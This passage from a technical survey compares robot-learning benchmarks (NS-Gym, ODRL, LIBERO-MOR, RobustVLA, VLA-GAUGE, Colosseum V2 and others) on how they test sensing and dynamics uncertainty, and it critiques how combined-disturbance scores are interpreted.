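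The agent sees its state in all of these tasks. It also knows which environment each piece of data came from, so it is in effect told that the dynamics have changed, but not how. It learns before the final evaluation, sometimes from a fixed set of only 5,000 target transitions, so the score doesn't reflect what went wrong while it adapted.

ODRL accounts for the possibility that a changed body is harder to control even for an agent that knows about the change, a problem the Real-World RL Suite does not resolve. Lyu and colleagues rescale each score so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Suppose a random policy scores zero and an expert scores 1,000 under normal gravity but only 400 under high gravity. An agent that scores 200 under high gravity is 800 points below the normal-gravity expert, but even the expert loses 600 points under high gravity. The agent's rescaled score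 is 50 because it scores half as much as the high-gravity expert.

A tester should calculate the interaction from raw scores, though, and report the expert's losses beside it. Rescaled scores don't work for this calculation because half of the expert's score is 500 points under normal gravity and 200 under high gravity, so adding or subtracting percentages from different conditions mixes units.

Other suites focus on uncertainty about the state. Banerjee and Goan describe POPGym as a rigorous test of partial observation that requires the dynamics to stay the same within each episode. A suite with that restriction could still test compound uncertainty if the dynamics differed between episodes without the agent being told. For example, an agent would still have to discover that a wheel was loose, even if it stayed loose for the whole episode. Banerjee and Goan say that Gym4ReaL covers more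 real-world challenges and POBAX covers more forms of partial observation, but that neither measures how the two kinds of uncertainty interact.

### Changes with and without notice

*NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on dynamics that change over time. It adds changing parameters to standard control tasks, grid worlds and simulated robots. The tester chooses a schedule for when a parameter changes and an update rule for how it changes. In one example, the pole on a cart grows heavier at every step, and gravity changes by a random amount every third step. NS-Gym is therefore the most natural choice for testing a fault that appears mid-episode.

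The toolkit can also give the agent no notice of a change, a flag identifying which parameter has changed, or both the flag and the size of the change. Comparing scores across these settings can separate two failures that an ordinary score combines. Suppose an agent averages 50 points with no notice, 80 with the flag and 95 with the flag and the size. It loses 30 points by not noticing the change promptly and another 15 by not knowing how large it was. As with the other comparison agents, the tester needs a control group, which here receives uninformative flags.

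When dynamics are random, the size of the change that NS-Gym reports doesn't show the direction of the change. For an ordinary number such as gravity, NS-Gym reports the difference between the old and new values. For a set of probabilities, it reports the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has moved and how far. Suppose a robot on ice goes where it intends 60% of the time and otherwise slips equally often to either side. The reported distance is the same whether that figure rises to 80% or falls to 40%, so the agent knows how much the ice has changed but not whether it has become more or less slippery.

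An agent that plans ahead can also request a model of the environment from the toolkit. With detailed notice, it gets the current dynamics. Otherwise, it gets the original dynamics, even if they have since changed. A planner that relies on an outdated model is like the robot that steers with the dynamics of a healthy wheel. Comparing the two settings shows how much the outdated model hurts performance.

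NS-Gym gives the agent the current state in each observation, along with the notifications and the number of steps since the episode began. Keplinger and colleagues keep the standard Gymnasium interface, so a tester could add a layer that masks or blurs the state. Testing safety would need another addition, because the interface returns a reward but no separate count of violations.

### Combining parts of different suites

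Together, these suites contain most of the parts needed to test uncertainty about state and dynamics at once. ODRL has joints with a restricted range, and the Real-World RL Suite has sensors that stick at their last value. If a running robot commands its foot to bend further and the foot's angle reading doesn't change, either the joint has reached a new limit or the sensor has stuck. The robot should keep running normally if only the sensor has failed, but shift work to its other joints if the joint's range is restricted.

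The torso's motion might show whether the foot's sensor or its joint is stuck, which the foot's own reading can't. If the robot pushes hard with that foot, its torso should move differently when the joint is free. The tester can adjust the ambiguity by adding noise to the torso sensors, then use a set of filters to check that both explanations stay plausible during normal running and that a hard push distinguishes them. The tester can then run the usual two-by-two design. The condition with both faults is a good test because an agent that correctly decides the sensor is stuck may then wrongly assume that the joint is fine.

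Banerjee and Goan's POMDP-Robust-Gym would provide such scenarios ready-made, but their paper only specifies the benchmark and does not supply it. The paper offers the Walker2D study as a template. For tests mainly concerned with constraint violations, safe-control-gym may be easier to start with than any of the suites below.

| Suite | Can it hide state and dynamics together? | Does its protocol test each alone? | Can the evaluator know θ? | Can θ change mid-episode? | Does it record safety? |
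|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bodies and a spring | Yes | No | Yes | No | Stability only |
| Real-World RL Suite | Yes | Each difficulty, but not the two groups | Yes, the tester can fix it | No | Yes, as an option |
| Robust-Gymnasium | Yes, on the MuJoCo and robosuite tasks | Mostly | Yes, the tester sets it | Yes | Only on tasks without changed dynamics |
| CARL | Only in image-based tasks, unless the tester masks the state | Dynamics only | Yes | Normally fixed | No |
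| ODRL | No, the state is visible | Dynamics only | Yes | No | No |
| NS-Gym | No, unless the tester masks the state | Dynamics only | Yes | Yes | No |

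## What the robot manipulation suites test

The manipulation suites mostly test vision-language-action models, which usually receive images, an instruction and readings of the arm's own position. In a simulated test, the model predicts a short run of movements, often about ten steps, and the simulator carries them out before the model gets new images. The attempt succeeds if a program detects within the time limit that the goal has been met, for example that the butter is in the basket.

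Many models now succeed almost every time on LIBERO, the most common set of tasks. Sawada and Kasahara ran 2,000 undisturbed attempts per model, and four of their six main models succeeded in 93.9% to 97.6% of them. They also tested MINERVA, a policy with 0.54 million parameters that receives a task number instead of a written instruction. It succeeded 93.9% of the time, within three points of OpenVLA-OFT, which is about 14,000 times as large. A high score on LIBERO therefore doesn't show that a model understands instructions, because a policy can get one by learning 40 routines. Scores this close to 100% also make models hard to rank, so researchers began disturbing the same tasks.

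### One disturbance per episode

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies 22 disturbances to LIBERO's 40 tasks, each at three severities. Ten affect the images, four the instruction, three the readings of the arm's position, three the commands and two the scene. Across 93,800 episodes, seven models succeeded 79% to 97% of the time without disturbances and 40% to 63% with them.

Two of the tests created state uncertainty. On average, the models kept 33% of their clean success rate when a patch hid part of the image and 39% when noise corrupted the reading of the gripper's pose. Two other tests created dynamics uncertainty, and the models kept 48% when commands took effect late and 70% when the mass and friction of objects changed. The table shows results for π0.5, which succeeded 97% of the time in the clean condition.

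| Disturbance | Mild (%) | Medium (%) | Strong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the image hidden (10%, 20%, 40%) | 62.0 | 45.0 | 21.5 |
| Noise in the gripper's position (1, 3, 5 cm) and angle | 68.5 | 48.0 | 31.0 |
| Commands delayed (1, 3, 5 steps) | 72.5 | 63.5 | 35.0 |
| Mass and friction changed (by a factor of up to 1.25, 1.5, 2) | 66.5 | 70.5 | 71.0 |
| Image compressed (JPEG quality 90, 50, 20) | 74.5 | 68.0 | 59.5 |
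| Irrelevant objects added (1, 3, 5) | 75.5 | 82.0 | 93.0 |

Some of these losses probably don't come from the named disturbance. JPEG compression at quality 90 is hard to see, yet it lowered π0.5's score by 22.5 points and that of another model, AVA-VLA, by 34. Adding one irrelevant object lowered π0.5's score by 21.5 points, but adding five lowered it by only 4. Widening the range of mass and friction caused no further loss after the initial drop.

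The time limit may contribute to the gap. Chen, Li and colleagues stop every episode after 220 steps, whereas Sawada and Kasahara allow 520 for the ten longest tasks. A model that failed all ten would score at most 75%, which is close to π0.5's results under many mild disturbances. But the 220-step limit also applies to clean episodes, so it can't explain the gap alone. Running the disturbance code at zero strength would be a good check.

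The initial drop can distort measurements of how disturbances interact. Suppose that switching on any one disturbance lowers the score by 22 points, and switching on two also lowers it by 22. Adding the separate losses would predict a loss of 44 points, so the pair would seem to do much less harm than expected. Until someone explains the initial drop, the change in score from mild to strong disturbances is better evidence. By that measure, hidden images, noisy readings and delays each lowered π0.5's score by about 40 points, while changes in mass and friction did not lower it.

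Some of the regret under noisy position readings is also avoidable. When Chen, Li and colleagues replaced all of π0.5's position readings with zeros, it still succeeded 70.5% of the time, compared with 31.0% under strong noise. A policy that recognized the noise could ignore the readings and recover about 40 percentage points, assuming that the noise affects only the model's input, as the paper describes.

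Each episode contains at most one disturbance so that researchers can trace a failure to its source. The suite therefore can't test whether two disturbances, such as noisy readings and late commands, have a larger or smaller effect together than the sum of their separate effects. That test requires episodes with neither disturbance, with each one alone, and with both, and the suite lacks the last group. Even if a tester added it, 200 episodes per group would leave a standard error of up to 7 percentage points on the difference between the combined effect and that sum.

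### Are actions the most fragile channel?

*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested models under 17 disturbances on LIBERO and concluded that they were least robust to disturbed actions. π0, a predecessor of π0.5, succeeded 96% of the time without disturbances. Its average success rate was 44% under disturbed actions, 63% under disturbed images, 75% under changes to the environment and 81% under altered instructions.

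This ranking depends on how severe each disturbance is. Guo and colleagues also compare channels by expressing noise as a share of each channel's maximum value. At 2.5%, noise in the commands reduced π0's success to 52.4%, and at 5% the model failed completely. But equal shares are not equally difficult, because errors in movement can accumulate over many steps while errors in separate pixels partly average out. Sawada and Kasahara instead calibrate their actuator faults by effect, with three severities that make the arm miss its intended path by about 10, 20 and 40 millimetres when it gets no feedback.

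Two of Guo and colleagues' disturbances show the difference between unpredictable noise and a fault an agent could learn. One adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.3 to every command, and the other adds a constant bias of 0.03. If commands are small movements and nothing corrects the errors, both cause a similar drift over 100 steps (√100 × 0.3 = 3 for the noise and 100 × 0.03 = 3 for the bias).

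π0 succeeded 31.4% of the time with the noise and 23.0% with the bias. No policy can predict the noise, but one that worked out the bias could subtract it and should succeed almost as often as in the clean condition. Guo and colleagues' method, which trains a model to withstand disturbances, raised success under the bias to only 42.3%. A comparison policy that is told the bias would show how much of the remaining loss adaptation could recover.

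### Several disturbances at once

Guo and colleagues also tested pairs of randomly chosen disturbances, one to the model's inputs and one to its outputs. Under these pairs, their trained model succeeded 14.5 percentage points more often than π0. Some of the pairs come close to compound uncertainty, but the experiment can't measure how the two disturbances interact because it compares training methods, not each pair with its disturbances applied separately.

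*VLA-GAUGE* chooses its combinations systematically. It divides disturbances into three categories: visual information, such as lighting; spatial structure, such as object size or camera position; and control execution, such as noisy commands or a changed starting pose. Its screening procedure has three stages:

1. Test 268 settings one at a time on two reference models in 18 scenarios. For each property, keep the setting that does the most harm and the one that best separates the two models.
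2. Test all seven combinations of the three categories. Keep the most harmful combination with one category, with two and with three.
3. Within each of these, build up a set of disturbances, starting with the least harmful. Keep the most harmful set that doesn't reduce both models to zero.

The procedure measures harm as the harmonic mean of the two models' losses, so a combination scores high only if both losses are large. Losses of 90% and 10% give a harmonic mean of 18%, while losses of 50% and 50% give 50%.

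The researchers then tested 12 models on 270 scenarios under the three selected combinations. The scores below are percentages of each model's clean performance.

| Categories | Number of disturbances | Average of 12 models | π0.5 | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2 | 16.5 | 43.0 | 52.4 |
| Control and spatial | 4 | 8.5 | 17.7 | 3.5 |
| All three | 8 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 0.9 |

The average score falls from 16.5 to 2.9 as the number of categories rises from one to three, but the number of disturbances also rises from two to eight. Eight disturbances could produce a score this low without interacting. If each left 64% of successes intact and their effects multiplied, just under 3% would remain.

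The scores are also too low to show much more. The models' average success rate was only 22.3% before any disturbance, so keeping 2.9% of that rate means roughly one success in 150 attempts. Of the 36 scores, 34 are no higher than 17.7.

*VLA-GAUGE* tested single disturbances only on the two reference models, in the 18 screening scenarios, so it has no matched single-disturbance results for its 12 models. At the worst settings, the two reference models averaged 30.4 with noisy commands alone and 13.6 with a changed starting pose alone. If the two effects multiplied, the score under both disturbances would be about 4. On the full set of scenarios, the same models scored 43.0 and 12.8 under both. These higher scores are not evidence that one disturbance cancelled the other, because the scenarios differ and the selected combination need not use the worst settings.

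These scores show that current models are fragile, but they do not show how often robots will fail in use, because the failures were found by a search. The selected combinations can still be useful for training. Demonstrations recorded under the four-disturbance combination raised π0.5's score by 31.8 points in 11 held-out scenarios, compared with 10.9 points from LIBERO-Plus data that varied one factor at a time. However, the four-disturbance demonstrations used the same kinds of disturbance as the test.

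A simpler approach is to apply every disturbance together. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) has 19 perturbations across 28 tasks for one or two robot arms. Eighteen are individual changes, and the other, called All, applies those 18 at once. A high score under All would be strong evidence of robustness to that particular mixture. But as with the combined test in LIBERO-CTRL, a low score would not identify which of the 153 pairs of changes was responsible.

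"All" also needs a more precise definition, because a single instruction can't undergo all four of the changes that affect it. One rewords the instruction, another replaces it with an instruction for a different task, a third replaces it with random words, and the fourth removes it.

Another problem is that scores can be low even without disturbances. With two arms, π0.5 succeeded in only 12.6% of undisturbed episodes. On average, rewording the instruction removed about 64% of its successes, and changing the starting poses removed 51%. If these losses multiplied, the two changes together would leave a success rate of about 2%, or four or five successes in 200 episodes, before the other changes had any effect.

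Changing the instructions barely affected Morgan and colleagues' other model, ACT, probably because it did not use them. A policy can therefore appear robust to a faulty input because it never uses that input.

*Colosseum V2* does not test compound uncertainty, because its three "action" changes alter object sizes and starting poses but not the physics. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out uncertain friction. To check the suite against a real arm, they ran ACT on five tasks under seven conditions. Success rates in simulation accounted for about half of the variation in success rates on the real arm.

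Applying all the disturbances at once can also obscure the most interesting comparison. Sawada and Kasahara's PredVLA is a recurrent policy that uses its own prediction errors to adjust its internal state as it acts, which might help it cope with a faulty sensor and a faulty actuator together. It withstood several of the physical disturbances fairly well, but its trouble with reworded instructions largely determines its result on the combined test. A test with only the sensor and actuator faults would be far more informative.

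### Changes that a policy has to discover

A change in dynamics tests adaptation only if it changes what the policy should do. π0.5 performed steadily on LIBERO as mass and friction varied, which suggests that the same movements often work there for light and heavy objects. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) gave LIBERO objects the mass of realistic contents without changing their shape, and signalled the change through words or images. The models did not reliably adjust their movements. Three policies were partial exceptions, but none slowed down when lifting heavier objects, as people do.

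Physical properties matter more in *PhyDEX* (2026), where policies have to infer them to complete the tasks. Its real-world test objects include three cubes that look the same, but one has uniform mass, one has a metal insert near a corner, and one is hollow. The robot has to move them to tell them apart. Most policies score near zero on the benchmark, and the best one that relies on vision alone averages 6%. Making the tasks less varied raises the scores but doesn't solve the problem. The benchmark also includes a comparison policy that is given the true properties.

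*ADAPT* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces *DynAfford*, which tests whether household robots notice that an object is unavailable. A microwave may be in use, a pan already used, or a cloth dirty, and the instruction doesn't mention it. The robot can wait for the microwave or clean the cloth before continuing. About half of the dataset has such a problem, and the rest consists of ordinary episodes for comparison. The researchers kept only tasks that a planner could still solve, so impossible tasks can't explain a drop in performance.

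The paper describes objects whose availability changes over time, but its construction procedure introduces the problem at the start of the episode. The robot therefore faces mostly state uncertainty, as in *IS-Bench*. It has to discover the object's condition but doesn't have to learn new rules of motion.

Adding a module that checks the object and chooses a remedy raised success rates in unfamiliar rooms by up to 73.2% in relative terms. The module checks only objects already known to cause such problems, so it starts with a useful prior, as does the *ActionShift* adapter that has a list of candidate interfaces. Overall scores in familiar and unfamiliar rooms are not directly comparable, because an object is unavailable in 80% of the test tasks in familiar rooms but in only 50% of those in unfamiliar ones.

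### Time, memory and the means to adapt

A policy can adapt within an episode only if it has time to notice a change. *VLA-GAUGE* allows 1.1 times the average number of steps people take. If people average 200 steps, the robot gets 220, so it has only 20 left for probing unless it works faster than they do. In about half of the trials, some settings can change one third and two thirds of the way through, so what the robot learns may soon be out of date.

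An agent can detect some faults quickly. With the constant bias of 0.03, an arm that tried to stay still for ten steps would drift by 0.3 units. If its position readings had a typical error of 0.1 units, the agent could probably detect the drift and start correcting for it after those ten steps, which are less than 5% of a 220-step limit.

The policy also needs memory, because it has to compare its past commands with their effects. A policy with memory won't necessarily use it this way. AVA-VLA is designed to use the history of the task, but it kept only 55% of its clean success rate when its commands were disturbed, the lowest share of the seven models in *LIBERO-MOR*. Chen, Li and colleagues introduced the disturbances only during evaluation, so AVA-VLA may never have learned to use that history to diagnose a fault. *StateMem* (2026) uses RoboMemArena, a suite of 26 simulated tasks that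 require memory, such as counting or keeping track of hidden objects. These tasks test memory for the state but not for changed dynamics.

Finally, the policy needs a way to change its behaviour based on experience. *PhysMem* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) lets a robot planner do this without changing its weights. The planner records what happens, proposes explanations and tests them through further interaction before relying on them. This is meant to keep it from rigidly applying old lessons after conditions change. *ActionShift* tests adapters that infer an unfamiliar control interface, but most of the suites below test policies that have no comparable mechanism, so they mainly measure how robust a policy is without adapting.

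| Suite | Can it disturb sensing and dynamics together? | Does it test each alone? | Is there a lasting change in dynamics to learn? | What opportunity is there to adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | No, the dynamics stay the same | Sensing only | No | One attempt per variant |
| LIBERO-CTRL | Yes, but only with four other changes | Yes, from matched starting positions | Yes, such as a lag | Up to 520 steps; PredVLA adjusts its internal state |
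| LIBERO-MOR | No, one disturbance per episode | Yes | Yes, such as a delay | 220 steps; AVA-VLA uses task history |
| VLA-GAUGE | Yes, using noisy commands | Only for two reference models | Not in the selected combinations | 10% more steps than people need |
| Colosseum V2 | No, the physics stays the same | Sensing only | No | Little; it tests fixed policies |
| RobustVLA | Yes, in random pairs | Yes, but not matched to the pairs | Yes, a constant bias | Little; robustness comes from earlier training |
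| DynAfford | No, it mainly changes the state | State only | No | The robot can wait or clean |
| ActionShift | No, the state is visible | Dynamics only | Yes, an unfamiliar interface | Adapters can infer the interface |
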